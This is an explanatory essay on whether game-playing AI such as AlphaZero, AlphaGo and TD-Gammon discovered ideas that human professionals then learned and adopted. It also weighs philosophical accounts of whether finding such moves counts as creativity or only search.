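| Layer 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 |
| Layer 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 |

The boards were about equally varied in both sets of games, but the network's layer 19 representations of AlphaZero's games had a rank about 5% higher. This difference is at most suggestive, because the network learned from AlphaZero's own games and may represent such positions in finer detail whether or not they contain better ideas. Rank also measures variety, which can include a variety of mistakes.

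Schut and colleagues next looked for individual concepts. AlphaZero's search selects one line of play and rejects others. They looked for a direction in the network's activity along which every step of the selected line scored higher than the matching step of the rejected ones, and they kept that direction to as few of the network's units as possible. Such a direction might represent an aim of the selected line. To focus on ideas AlphaZero had learned late, they used only positions where it disagreed with a version of itself that was 75 Elo points weaker.

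This gave them many candidates, some of them familiar and some useful in only one position, so they applied two filters. The teachability filter kept only concepts that improved a student, an early version of AlphaZero that chose the finished program's move less than 20% of the time on that concept's positions. The student trained on some of these positions and was then tested on others. Positions illustrating a concept helped it more than random positions from AlphaZero's games did, which is good evidence that the examples had something in common. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

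The novelty filter compared how accurately each concept could be rebuilt from the main patterns of activity in AlphaZero's games and from those in the grandmasters' games. A concept passed if AlphaZero's patterns always did better. This removed 27.1% of the remainder, so about 18 of every 1,000 original candidates survived both filters. "Novel" here means less well represented in a sample of grandmaster games than in AlphaZero's games, as encoded by AlphaZero's network, so an idea could pass even if a chess book had described it long ago.

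### Teaching four grandmasters

The last test was whether people could learn the concepts. Lichess' *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* names the participants as Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player first solved a set of puzzles, usually four for each of three concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, without explanation in words, and solved new puzzles on the same concepts.

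In the preprint, the scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), the journal version, gives the number of puzzles.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Extra puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 5 |
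| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 1 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | 11 |

(Seven out of 15 is 47%. The preprint's 44% fits seven out of 16.)

The whole result therefore rests on 11 puzzles, five of them from one player. Of the 13 concepts tested, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If rises and falls were equally likely, eight or more of the ten changes would be rises about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but their counts imply a standard error of at least 0.32. Their description of the study as a proof of concept is fair.

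The study had no control group, a flaw that a larger sample would not have fixed. The AI student had a comparison with random positions, but no grandmaster studied random AlphaZero games between the two sets of puzzles. The players may just have learned that the answers tended to be strange and started looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that players at this level look for unobvious moves anyway. That may be so, but the player whose score rose from zero to five had evidently not been finding them before.

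The study also counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. This is usually a sensible standard because AlphaZero is much stronger than any person, but the preprint includes puzzles in which several moves were about equally good. In those puzzles, a grandmaster who chose another good move would have been marked wrong, and would have gained points by learning to predict AlphaZero's choices, even without playing better chess.

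Lichess objects on different grounds that the grandmasters may have known the concepts but missed the calculations. In the queen sacrifice, any grandmaster understands why a pawn on h6 can be a weakness, but it is hard to see five moves ahead that this weakness lets White give up the queen. AlphaZero's search examines far more lines than a person can, so it might find the move without any concept that the grandmaster lacks.

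We can't tell from the scores whether calculation was the grandmasters' only obstacle. Their improvement after a dozen examples suggests it wasn't, because nobody learns to calculate much better from 12 puzzles. But the examples may have shown them which moves to calculate, which would raise their scores even if they already knew every idea involved. A fairer test would give grandmasters the critical lines and ask them to judge the final positions. If they still disagreed with AlphaZero and were wrong more often, they would have to be worse at evaluating those positions.

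### New ideas or new weights?

Schut and colleagues suggest that people and AlphaZero differ largely in how they combine and weigh known concepts. AlphaZero puts less weight on material, for instance, and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other. In one position from the paper, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack the black king, and most players would capture a pawn and continue the attack. AlphaZero instead withdraws the queen and regroups on the other side, the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

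This reading fits the rest of the evidence better than the idea that AlphaZero understands chess in an entirely alien way. Its piece values are close to the conventional ones, probes find familiar concepts in its network, and its typical plans have human precedents. One grandmaster in the study called a plan "useful" but "not natural", which suggests that they understood the idea but would not have trusted it.

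Schut and colleagues point out that describing a concept in words makes it sound familiar, because the words already have meanings. "Give up material for activity" describes both Nezhmetdinov's sacrifice and AlphaZero's, but a player couldn't use it to decide when to sacrifice. Kramnik told Doggers that AlphaZero seemed to find meaning in some patterns that make little sense to people, and he suspected that players were missing something important. Nobody has yet isolated such a pattern and shown that it is more than a complicated mixture of known ones.

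Correcting the weight that players give to a familiar idea can still be a real discovery. Move 37, for example, corrected the value that professionals gave to influence. Such a correction is useful to people if it holds across many positions. The early 3-3 invasion is easy to copy because it begins with the same move in any suitable corner. The queen sacrifice is much harder to learn from, because it would lose if one black pawn were a single square further back.

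## Did professionals adopt the new ideas, and did they play better?

Backgammon players changed their openings based on a self-taught program's recommendations in the early 1990s, more than twenty years before AlphaGo. Players roll dice to move their checkers in opposite directions along a track of 24 points. Landing on a lone enemy checker sends it back to the start. Two checkers on the same point are safe and block the opponent.

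### Backgammon's opening moves

The program was TD-Gammon, a neural network that trained by self-play. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) explains that after each move, training shifted the network's estimate of the previous position towards its estimate of the new one, and at the end of the game it shifted the last estimate towards the actual result. A version that received only the positions of the checkers reached a strong intermediate level. The versions that played against experts also received calculated features that human players consider important, so they were not entirely self-taught.

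For 30 years, nearly all experts had played the opening rolls 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1 by slotting, which means using the 1 to move a checker from their 6 point to their 5 point, where it stands alone. The opponent has a good chance of hitting that checker, but if the next roll misses, the player can quickly build a strong blocking position. TD-Gammon rated it better to use the 1 to split the two checkers furthest from home. In 1992 Bill Robertie, a former world champion, published the program's analysis in a backgammon magazine. A few top players tried the split and had some notable tournament successes, and others followed. By 1995, according to Tesauro, slotting had almost disappeared from tournaments.

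TD-Gammon was not superhuman when this happened. Robertie estimated that version 1.0 would lose 0.2 to 0.25 points per game against world-class players, and it lost 13 points over 51 games against three experts. It was weaker than they were in some endgames, where a person could often calculate the better play. But Kit Woolsey, then one of the world's top players, thought a later version's judgement of unclear positions was far better than his own. A program can therefore correct experts on one kind of decision while still losing to them overall.

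Some of TD-Gammon's corrections went well beyond the opening. In the final match of the 1988 World Cup, Joe Sylvester, the world's highest-rated player, rolled a double four, which gives a player four moves of four points each. He used two of them to build a block on his 7 point, and three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon would have used those two to move a pair of checkers from the 21 point to the 17 point. Players had thought the 21 point was the better place for a defensive pair. TD-Gammon's analysis rated its own play nearly a tenth of a point higher, and experts concluded that they had undervalued the 17 point in general.

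Like AlphaGo's search, this analysis used rollouts, but it ran thousands for each option, with different dice each time. TD-Gammon played both sides, so its misjudgements could have affected the comparison. Tesauro replies that even rollouts by intermediate-level programs had proved reliable in most normal positions. The tournament successes are evidence for the split that depends less on TD-Gammon's judgement, although Tesauro doesn't say how many there were.

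### Measuring 71 years of professional Go

Go has much better records. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021. It used only the first 60 moves of each game, because earlier work suggested that players learned most from AI in that part.

To measure the quality of each move, the researchers had KataGo, the program that also chose move 37, pick a move in every position. KataGo then estimated the player's chance of winning after its own move and after the professional's. The quality score is 100 minus the difference between the two estimates in percentage points. If KataGo's move gives a 52% chance and the professional's gives 49%, the professional's move scores 97.

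To measure novelty, the researchers compared each game with all the earlier ones in the database and found its first novel move, meaning the first move that produced a sequence not seen before. The novelty score is 60 minus the number of that move, so a game whose first novel move is move 10 scores 50. By this definition, 99% of games had a novel move by move 21, and more than half of the novel moves came before move 10.

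After adjusting for differences between players, the researchers were surprised to find that the quality of play barely changed from 1950 to 2016. It rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. Novelty scores had been falling slowly, because each year's games add to the record and make an unprecedented sequence harder to reach, but they also jumped after superhuman AI arrived.

Shin and colleagues then used regression, a statistical method for separating several influences on one outcome. They estimated how a move's quality depended on whether it came after superhuman AI and whether it was the novel move of its game. They let the effect of novelty differ between the two periods and accounted for the player and the move number. This table combines their estimates, in percentage points of winning chance relative to ordinary moves before superhuman AI.

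| | Before | After | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary moves | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Novel moves | −0.61 | 0.50 | 1.11 |
| Gap between them | 0.61 | 0.09 | |

Before superhuman AI, a novel move scored about 0.61 points below an ordinary one. The gap then shrank by about 0.52 points, to about 0.09. By these estimates, novel moves improved more than ordinary ones but were still slightly worse, although Scientific American's *AI’s Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* reported that they now contributed more to quality than known moves.

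Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so if the gains simply add up, a player who improved by 0.6 percentage points per move would gain about 18 percentage points of winning chance against an opponent who hadn't improved.

It is less clear that novelty caused the improvement. Only one move in each game, or about one in 60, counts as novel, so an extra 0.52 points on that move adds less than 0.01 to the average for the whole opening. Ordinary moves improved by 0.60. Novel moves may have helped indirectly, by leading to positions that professionals then handled better, but the regression doesn't test this, and Shin and colleagues leave it for future research. Marc Lanctot, one of AlphaGo's developers, goes further in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), writing that the study showed human play improving because of the creative moves of superhuman AI.

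### Did they only memorise?

Shin and colleagues checked in three ways whether professionals had improved only by memorising what programs play. They first removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice, and found that the remaining moves had improved too. Moves 21 to 50 had also improved, even though almost every position at that stage is new to the players. Finally, they examined the reply a player made just after the opponent had first departed from KataGo's choices. These replies were better too, although a memorised line would have run out by then.

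They ran similar checks on novelty. The jump remained when they counted only novel moves that KataGo would not have played. It also remained after they added 600,000 moves from games between AI players to the database and dated them just before superhuman AI arrived, so that moves professionals copied from those games would no longer count as novel.

These results make it unlikely that professionals were only reciting whole openings, but memorising could still explain part of the improvement. A joseki occupies a single corner, so a player can use a memorised one even when the whole-board position is new. When a move differs from KataGo's choice, the player may have learned it from another program. And 600,000 moves make only about 10,000 openings of 60 moves, a tiny sample of what programs can produce. But a player who has memorised many corner sequences must still judge which one suits the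 rest of the board, and the improvement after move 20 suggests that professionals got better at this too.

Access to a program seems to have mattered more than watching AlphaGo. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) summarises a study by Choi and colleagues of the quality of Go moves. In that study, quality stayed fairly level until a free deep-learning engine came out in early 2017, about a year after AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol. It then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and the gain levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

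Bilalić and colleagues also describe a natural experiment with Go players who could not use the new engine because they were serving in the South Korean army when it came out. They did not improve significantly, while players who had the engine did. This is the best evidence that the programs caused the improvement, although the soldiers may also have had less time to study.

### Why chess players gained less

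Bilalić and colleagues looked for a similar improvement in chess. They compared more than 11.6 million moves from 1985 to 2021 with the choices of a recent version of Stockfish. The moves came from games by each year's top 20 players overall, top 20 under age 20, and top 20 over 65. The top 20 overall mostly improved gradually, in step with the engines, but their play didn't jump when engines with neural networks arrived in the late 2010s. Their accuracy even fell in 2020 and 2021. The question isn't settled, though. *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters*, a smaller study of 2.8 million moves that two of the same researchers, Bilalić and Vaci, conducted, found a substantial improvement linked to neural networks.

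The larger study could also have missed some real gains. It left out the first ten moves of each game, which top players mostly know by heart, and some of what they learned from the new engines concerned those moves. It also counted any move that Stockfish rated below its own choice as a loss of accuracy, even if a human opponent would have found the move very hard to answer.

But Go players had much more to learn than chess players. Bilalić and colleagues cite ratings of about 2,000 Elo for the best Go program before DeepMind's, almost 4,000 for the best human player, and over 5,000 for AlphaZero. In chess, engines had already reached about 3,050 when the best human was at about 2,850. Within about a year, Go players went from having programs that were of little use to them to having programs far stronger than any person. Chess players had been training with superhuman engines for a decade,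 and the new engines were only slightly stronger than the old ones, though they played in a different style.

### Carlsen's sacrifices

The best-known player to adopt that style was Magnus Carlsen, then the world champion. From July 2018 to October 2020 he played a record 125 games without losing in classical chess, which has slow time limits. After winning a tournament in Norway in June 2019, he named as influences AlphaZero and the grandmaster Daniil Dubov, who had helped him prepare for his 2018 title match. Doggers (2019), in *Carlsen Wins 2019 Norway Chess With Round To Spare*, quotes him as saying, "In essence I've become a very different player in terms of style".

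Carlsen also had other explanations for his success. McGourty (2019) reports that he still had unused ideas from the title match, and that after playing badly in 2017 and 2018 he was very eager to regain his position in the rankings. In a 2022 interview covered in Doggers's *Lex Fridman With Magnus Carlsen*, he said that opening preparation had helped him a lot in 2019. Neural networks were new to chess then and evaluated many positions differently from older engines. Some of his rivals at top events didn't use them, or didn't use them well, and Carlsen thought this could give a huge advantage to players who did. He sacrificed many pawns that year and enjoyed it, but opponents later found more solid openings that gave him fewer chances to sacrifice.

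By this account, much of Carlsen's advantage was a head start. Bilalić and colleagues' figures are consistent with that, because Carlsen's accuracy in 2018 and 2019 was among the best of his career but slightly below his peak of 2012 and 2013. An idea can win games while opponents are unprepared for it and stop winning once everyone has studied it, even if the idea itself is as good as before.

Carlsen credited AlphaZero by name, but he couldn't have used it to check his own openings, because DeepMind never released it. DeepMind published ten of its games in December 2017 and about 200 more a year later. *Game Changer* followed in January 2019 with many more games. New in Chess says the book was launched at the Wijk aan Zee tournament, where much of the world elite was playing. A grandmaster could learn from these games that AlphaZero gave up pawns for long-term pressure, but not whether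 a pawn sacrifice would work in an opening that AlphaZero hadn't played.

Players could answer that question with Leela Chess Zero, a free engine that imitated AlphaZero's method. It came out in 2018 and beat Stockfish 53.5 to 46.5 in a 2019 match, according to the University of Oslo (2019). Stockfish added its own neural network in 2020. So although DeepMind supplied the training method and the famous examples, players probably did most of the detailed work at home with open engines.

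The openings that changed most after 2019 fit this account. Doknjas (2022), in *How the AI Revolution Impacted Chess (1/2)*, singles out the advance of the rook's pawn towards the enemy king, which AlphaZero had made famous. It became especially popular against the Grünfeld Defence. In that opening Black puts a bishop on g7, next to the castled king, and White's pawn attacks the squares around the king. The approach spread quickly from 2019, as top players were taking up the new engines. Doknjas says these engines rate this old idea much more highly than earlier ones did, which gave players reason to trust it in positions where they would once have rejected it.

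### More varied or more alike?

Players who all learn from the same few programs might end up playing the same way. In *When machines take over*, Anicker (2025) studied professional chess through interviews, forums and 271 hours of transcribed commentary. He argues that chess used to have rival schools with different principles of good play, but that these have become basically irrelevant because all professionals now have the same engines and accept their evaluations. *AI-powered mechanisms as judges* (2022) also suggests that top players now play more like engines, since their moves lose less than they used to, as measured by an engine.

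Players don't always play the moves they agree are best. Anicker also finds that some deliberately choose slightly inferior moves early on to avoid the opponent's computer preparation. He thinks this is the most likely reason for the fall in accuracy that Bilalić and colleagues found in 2020 and 2021. Carlsen similarly said in 2022 that, because everyone has strong engines, players no longer expect to find an opening that gives White a real advantage. Instead, he said, they look for moves that the engines miss, or miss at first, and that still lead to a draw if the opponent answers perfectly.

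In Go, novelty scores could have jumped because play became more varied or because players became more alike. If every professional switched in the same month to one new style of opening, the database would contain few games in that style, so each new game would at first depart early from the recorded games. Novelty would fall again only as games in the new style accumulated. A better test of variety would be to count the different openings in common use each year, as McGrath and colleagues did for five centuries of chess, and see whether the number has risen or fallen since 2017.

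### What adoption can establish

When professionals adopt a program's idea, that is some evidence the idea is good, but how strong that evidence is depends on why they adopted it. Backgammon players took up the split after some of them had won with it. Many chess players now adopt a move because an engine recommends it, and commentators also use an engine to judge the game. In that case, the players' agreement adds little evidence beyond the engine's strength.

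Adoption is better evidence that people had been missing something. Professionals make their living from these games, so they had a strong incentive to find such moves themselves. Yet backgammon players had slotted for 30 years, and the quality of Go openings, as measured by KataGo, had hardly changed in 66 years. Professionals in both games then changed their habits within a few years of encountering the programs, so they can't have had good reasons for rejecting the alternatives all along.

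It also shows that people can use at least some of the ideas, but they can do so without understanding them. Anicker quotes a commentator at the 2024 world championship who called the gap between players' computer preparation and their own understanding "terrible". Players often go wrong soon after their opponent leaves the line they have memorised, and Carlsen says that knowing only part of an engine's analysis can be worse than knowing none. The Go professionals' better replies to unexpected moves and Carlsen's use of pawn sacrifices in many different games are stronger evidence of understanding. Both also come from far more play than the study by Schut and colleagues, which tested four grandmasters on a few dozen puzzles.

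All of this learning depended on rules that decide who wins. A Go professional who doubted the early 3-3 invasion could play it against a program, try every reply that looked dangerous, and see who won. Backgammon players could settle an argument about slotting with a few thousand rollouts. How quickly players accepted these moves is therefore weak evidence of whether a program could produce something worth adopting in fields without such rules.

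## Is finding such moves creativity, or only search?

Professionals learned from AlphaGo's moves, but people still disagree about whether finding them took creativity, partly because the word covers several abilities that don't always occur together. Most AI researchers who write about creativity start from the British philosopher Margaret Boden's account of it.

### Boden's three kinds

Boden, in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, calls an idea creative if it is new, surprising and valuable. It may be new to history or only to the person who has it. Boden imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* comparing sleep to someone knitting up a torn sleeve. Her idea is creative even though Shakespeare had it first. Because AlphaGo Zero had seen no human games, its rediscovery of old corner sequences counts as creative by this standard, as do its departures from them.

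Boden distinguishes three ways of arriving at such ideas. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when physicists compared the atom to the solar system. Exploratory creativity finds new things within a conceptual space, Boden's term for a way of thinking that a community shares, such as a style of painting or a theory in chemistry. She compares it to leaving the motorway and finding a village that was already on the map. Transformational creativity changes the space so that people can have ideas they couldn't have had before.

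Her example of transformation in *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) is benzene. Chemists thought organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms until Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that benzene was a ring. His proposal opened up aromatic chemistry, which chemists went on to explore for many years.

Calling work exploratory does not belittle it in this scheme. Boden thinks that most of what professional artists and scientists do is exploratory, and that even Mozart mostly explored spaces he had opened up in rare moments of transformation.

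A new move in a game is harder to classify. Boden treats chess as a space too large for anyone to exhaust, which would make a new chess move exploratory. But she also describes the surprising play of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, as novel combinations of moves. She admits, too, that there is no sharp line between exploration and transformation, because even a trivial rule change makes something newly possible, and someone has to judge whether the change was superficial.

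### AlphaGo and animal insight

Halina asks how AlphaGo arrives at its moves, and borrows her standards from comparative psychology, the study of animal minds. Researchers in that field can't ask animals what they were thinking, so they have had to work out which behaviours would reveal it.

In one test, food hangs from a perch on a string too long for a bird to bring up with a single pull. Some ravens solve this on their first trial. One pecked at the string a few times, then pulled up a length, held it under its foot, reached down for more, and repeated this without a mistake until it had the food. Psychologists who call this insight suppose that the bird ran through the actions in its head before trying them. To do that, it would need some general knowledge of how objects behave, such as that a foot can stop a string from slipping.

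Halina concludes that AlphaGo can try out actions without committing to them, because its search can abandon a losing line before AlphaGo plays it. It can also evaluate a move it never made in training.

AlphaGo lacks knowledge that carries over from one domain to another. Its input is 48 grids of numbers that describe a 19-by-19 board, including where each colour has stones and how many empty points lie next to them. It has no information about anything else, and it could not play even variants of Go that human players pick up easily. AlphaZero is general only in its training method. DeepMind trained it separately for each game, and nothing it learned about shogi helps it play Go.

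Halina makes a good case on both counts, but many programs can try out moves in advance, including simple ones that play noughts and crosses. AlphaGo does this much more selectively, but without general knowledge, this ability would not help solve the problem of the candle and the box of tacks.

### What did AlphaGo transform?

Despite this, Halina thinks there is a compelling case that AlphaGo was responsible for transformational creativity "with respect to Go". Professionals shared a way of thinking about the game, taught partly through proverbs, and AlphaGo's games overturned some of it. In one proverb, the second line is "the route to defeat", but players now credit AlphaGo with the "giant crawl", a sequence of repeated plays on that line. Halina suspects that proverbs help people learn but also keep them from seeing alternatives, much as knowing what a box is for stops people from seeing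 it as a shelf.

The fact that AlphaGo left the rules of Go unchanged doesn't refute Halina, because Boden's conceptual spaces are ways of thinking, and the way professionals think about Go did change.

The weak point is the word "responsible", because causing other people to rethink something is different from rethinking it oneself. The telescope transformed astronomy, but astronomers did the rethinking. AlphaGo had no Go proverbs to give up, and its policy network went on predicting human moves as it had before the match. AlphaGo Zero is a better candidate for having rethought something, because its training raised and lowered the probabilities of whole corner sequences, which at least resembles a player changing their mind.

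The change in players' thinking may also have been too small to count as a transformation. *Transformational Creativity in Science* (2025) uses Boden's phrase "enabling constraints" for the assumptions that determine what makes sense in a field. The advice against a shoulder hit on the fifth line was not such an assumption, because any professional could have imagined the move, even though they would have thought it bad. Fan Hui saw the point of it in about ten seconds.

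Yet the benzene case may not have been so different from Go. Luke and Cronin argue in *Transformation Is All You Need* that a ring was never invalid for Kekulé, only so unusual that he was unlikely to see it. *Transforming Exploratory Creativity with DeLeNoX* (2021) also treats the distinction as one of degree, since some searches are limited by hard constraints and others by biases. This seems right, and it makes Halina's claim true but modest. Go players had a bias and AlphaGo's games corrected it, but the correction opened up far less than the benzene ring did.

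### Locked strategies

In *AlphaGo, Locked Strategies, and Eco-Cognitive Openness* (2019), the philosopher Lorenzo Magnani grants that the program's reasoning is sometimes amazing but calls it a weak kind of creativity. He studies abduction, which means forming a hypothesis to explain something. Someone who finds a broken glass on the floor may guess that the wind knocked it over, though it could have been the cat. In his view, a Go player reading ahead also forms hypotheses about which moves will lead to a good position.

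He calls these strategies "locked" because nothing else in the game can change. Players can't add stones of a new colour or make the board hexagonal, so they can get better only by finding better strategies.

Magnani contrasts this with medicine and science. A doctor making a diagnosis mostly chooses from a list of known diseases, so that part is locked too. But the evidence may include an unexpected symptom or the result of a new kind of scan, and the doctor can look up recent research. Scientists have even more freedom, because they can borrow an analogy or mathematics from an unrelated field. Magnani therefore ranks Go below diagnosis in creativity, and diagnosis below scientific discovery.

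A Go player never has to wonder which facts are relevant, because they are all on the board or in the record of earlier positions. In other fields, a large part of inventing something can be noticing that a seemingly unrelated fact matters.

But the lock is a feature of the game, so it applies to human players as well as programs. Magnani (2022), in *Human Abductive Cognition Vindicated*, accepts this and replies that human players are less locked, since they can draw on skills from the rest of their lives. Nobody concludes from Lee Sedol's career in Go that he couldn't invent anything outside it. Magnani's argument shows that Go gives players few chances to display other kinds of invention, but it can't show that a player who does well at Go lacks them.

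For that, he needs his further claim that the program's strategies come only from Go, which is the same limitation Halina identified. This limitation did not stop AlphaGo from beating Lee at Go, even though Lee could draw on a lifetime of other experience.

Magnani also cites a quantum model of memory in which the brain constantly exchanges energy with its surroundings, and points out that we can't switch off a brain as we can a laptop. Even if that model is correct, it doesn't follow that a machine can't use unexpected evidence. A robot with a camera also takes in a constant stream of information.

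Magnani (2025), in *Abductive Intelligence, Creativity, Generative AI*, extends the term "locked" to the strategies of large language models, which he says rely on existing datasets and have little contact with their surroundings. That description fits a model answering only from its training, but it fits much less well when the model can search the web, run a program it has written and read the result. Whether a strategy is locked has to be checked case by case, because it depends on what the system can observe and do.

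### Standards that cannot change

The American philosopher Sean Dorrance Kelly focuses more on the evaluator. In MIT Technology Review's *A philosopher argues that an AI can’t be an artist* (2019), he contrasts AlphaGo with the composer Arnold Schoenberg, who conducted a 1913 concert in Vienna that ended in a riot. Schoenberg arranged the twelve notes of the scale by rules that kept any one from predominating. Many listeners hated the result, but over time his work changed what people understood music to be.

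Kelly argues that the more fundamental kind of creativity, which changes our standards, can't happen in Go because a Go strategy is good if and only if it wins. AlphaGo changed professionals' opinions about which moves win, but what counts as winning was "simply not up for grabs". He calls Go a toy domain and concludes that success in it is no indication that a machine could achieve this kind of creativity.

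Kelly is right about Go, but his wider case against machine artists rests on a different argument. He grants that we could easily build a program that alters its own rules and writes music as strange as Schoenberg's once was. But he denies that we could properly hear that music as the expression of a vision for human good, since an algorithm is not a moral agent. This argument concerns how people should interpret a work, so a machine could fail Kelly's test and still invent a useful tool or a new theory.

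The psychologist Mark Runco also objects to the process more than the product. Budd and Scarfe (2026) report in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* that he calls the output of AI "pseudo-creativity", partly because AI systems don't find their own problems or have their own motives for solving them. They wonder whether this difference in process matters for reasoning, since a jet flies by a very different process from an albatross and nobody calls that pseudo-flight. The comparison works for motives but less well for finding problems, because choosing a good problem is itself a skill, and one that AlphaGo never had to use.

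Kelly also argues that machines can't massively surpass us in mathematics. If an AI announces a proof of a famous conjecture and mathematicians can follow it, he says, the machine hasn't far surpassed them. If they can't follow it, it isn't a proof, because proving something means proving it to someone.

Both halves of this argument have problems. Following a proof is usually much easier than finding one, and a student can learn in an afternoon a proof that took mathematicians generations to find. A machine could therefore be vastly better than people at finding proofs even if people understood every one of them. If nobody can follow a proof, a computer can still check each step against the rules of logic, and AI systems have since found computer-checked proofs of famous open problems. Kelly fears that accepting such proofs would reduce mathematics to "yes or no". That would be a loss to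 mathematicians, but it would not make the machine worse at finding proofs.

His comparison with Emmy Noether and Alexander Grothendieck is more convincing. They gave other mathematicians new forms of reasoning, and a clever proof of an old conjecture is weak evidence that its author could do this.

### Searching over rules

Boden, Halina and Kelly all rely on a difference between working within rules and changing them. The computer scientist Geraint Wiggins tried to make that difference precise in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems* (2006). His framework starts with a universe of all possible concepts and adds three sets of rules. R determines which concepts belong to the conceptual space, T determines how a particular creator moves through it, and E determines which concepts are valuable. Wiggins's own examples include chorales and benzene,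 and Go fits the same scheme.

| | Chorales in Bach's style | Benzene | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| R: what belongs | The rules of Bach's harmony | What chemists think a molecule can be | The legal moves |
| T: how a creator looks | An organist's training | A chemist's way of devising structures | A professional's habits, or AlphaGo's networks and search |
| E: what is good | Whether the harmony convinces | Whether the structure explains the data | Whether it wins |

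Wiggins thinks that Boden did not distinguish R, the rules that define a conceptual space, from T, the rules for searching it. Separating them lets us describe something as inside the space but out of a particular creator's reach. An expert organist and a beginner may follow the same rules of harmony, but only the expert can harmonise a tune convincingly at sight. Similarly, Move 37 was always legal, but professional habits led players away from it.

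When professionals later took up AlphaGo's ideas, they changed T, their technique for searching the possible moves. Wiggins does not count that as a paradigm shift, because improving a technique leaves the space of possibilities unchanged. Putting the proverbs into R would not support Halina's stronger claim, because R only determines whether something is a Go move at all, and bad moves qualify too.

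The scheme also shows a gap in Kelly's argument. Kekulé changed R but not E, since chemists still judged a proposed structure by whether it explained the data. A field can therefore change fundamentally while keeping the same standard of success. Go can't change in this way because its R and E are both fixed.

Changing the rules is not always the greater achievement. Wiggins points out that new rules might add only a single unimportant concept to the space. Finding an extremely well-hidden concept under the old rules may be more significant.

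Wiggins's most important observation is that sets of rules can themselves be searched. A chemist might consider several constraints on carbon molecules, such as unbranched chains, branched chains and rings, work out what each one allows, and compare the results with the data. The chemist is then exploring rules instead of molecules. For Wiggins, transformational creativity is exploratory creativity at this higher level. At a minimum, a change in R (the rules that define the space) or T (the rules for searching it) is worth making if it gives access to a new concept that is valuable under E (the existing rules of evaluation). *Creativity and Markov Decision Processes* (2024) sets out a version of his framework in which the higher-level search also covers rules of evaluation, so even Schoenberg's kind of change would be a search.

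Boden replied in 2009 that transformation is still distinct from exploration because it changes some of the initial rules, which exploration leaves alone. Both views can be right, since changing the rules may be a kind of search but is different from searching for a good move.

"Only search" is a poor objection until someone says what the program is searching. AlphaGo searched through legal moves, so it could not have found a new rule. A program that searched through sets of rules might find one, and it would still be only searching. Johnson, in *Search and notions of creativity*, observes that everything people do lies within the space of physically possible actions, so one could describe all human creativity as exploration too, but he doubts that we can meaningfully imagine searching a space that size. The rules of Go provide a complete list of legal moves at every turn, but for most inventions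 nobody starts with a usable list of possibilities.

Searching is also harder than the word "only" suggests. Ventura and Brown (2024), in *Creativity as Search for Small, Interesting Programs*, show how quickly blind search becomes hopeless. Three letters chosen at random make an English word 7.6% of the time. In Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary Library of Babel, which contains every possible 410-page book, they roughly estimate that one book in 10^655,980 consists entirely of English words, whether or not the words make sense together.

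Blind search would not have worked for AlphaGo. With about 325 empty points on the board at move 37, examining every sequence of the next ten moves at 10,000 positions a second would take more than 30 trillion years. AlphaGo had a minute or two, so nearly everything depended on which lines it examined. Ventura and Brown suggest that creativity may lie in discovering a good way to search. Credit for AlphaGo's way of searching is shared, because DeepMind's developers designed the search and the training, while the training produced the networks that guide the search.

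*Towards a Formal Creativity Theory* (2024) argues that we can tell transformation from well-prepared exploration only by fixing a starting point. AlphaGo Zero explores with a fixed technique if we start from the first move of a match, but its technique changed radically if we start from the randomly initialized network. Wiggins would still hesitate to call this change transformational, because he thinks a creator must be in some sense aware of its own rules to explore alternatives to them. AlphaGo Zero's training adjusted its network automatically, and the program could not examine or revise the training procedure.

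### How far does move 37 shift the odds?

DeepMind published AlphaGo's design, so nobody disputes that it searches. People disagree about whether the same methods could also invent things outside fixed rules (the "general" view) or work only within them (the "confined" view). Deciding whether to call move 37 creativity or search would not settle which view is right.

Evidence favours one view over another only if it was more likely on that view. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

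odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if general ÷ chance of the evidence if confined)

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that before the match someone gives "general" a probability of 20% and "confined" 80%. They think a very strong Go program would have a 95% chance of playing something like move 37 if its methods are general, and a 90% chance if they are confined. The ratio of those two chances is 1.056, so the odds of "general" rise from 0.25 to 0.264, and its probability rises from 20% to 20.9%. Someone who started at 80% would end at 80.9%, so the two should still disagree about as much as they did before the match.

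The result depends on the 90% figure, and there are good reasons to set it high. A program much stronger than people must sometimes play differently from them, and some of its better moves will be ones that experts had rejected. TD-Gammon overturned a standard backgammon opening before it was superhuman. We also know how ordinary search can lead AlphaGo to a move that its policy network gives a very low probability.

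Yet many people who watched the match felt they had learned something important about machines, and they may have been right. Before 2016, someone could reasonably have held a third view, that programs can only copy what people already do. In this table, that view has an initial probability of one half.

| View (all numbers invented) | Before | Chance of a move like 37 | After |
|---|---|---|---|
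| Copying | 50% | 1% | 1% |
| Confined | 40% | 90% | 78% |
| General | 10% | 95% | 21% |

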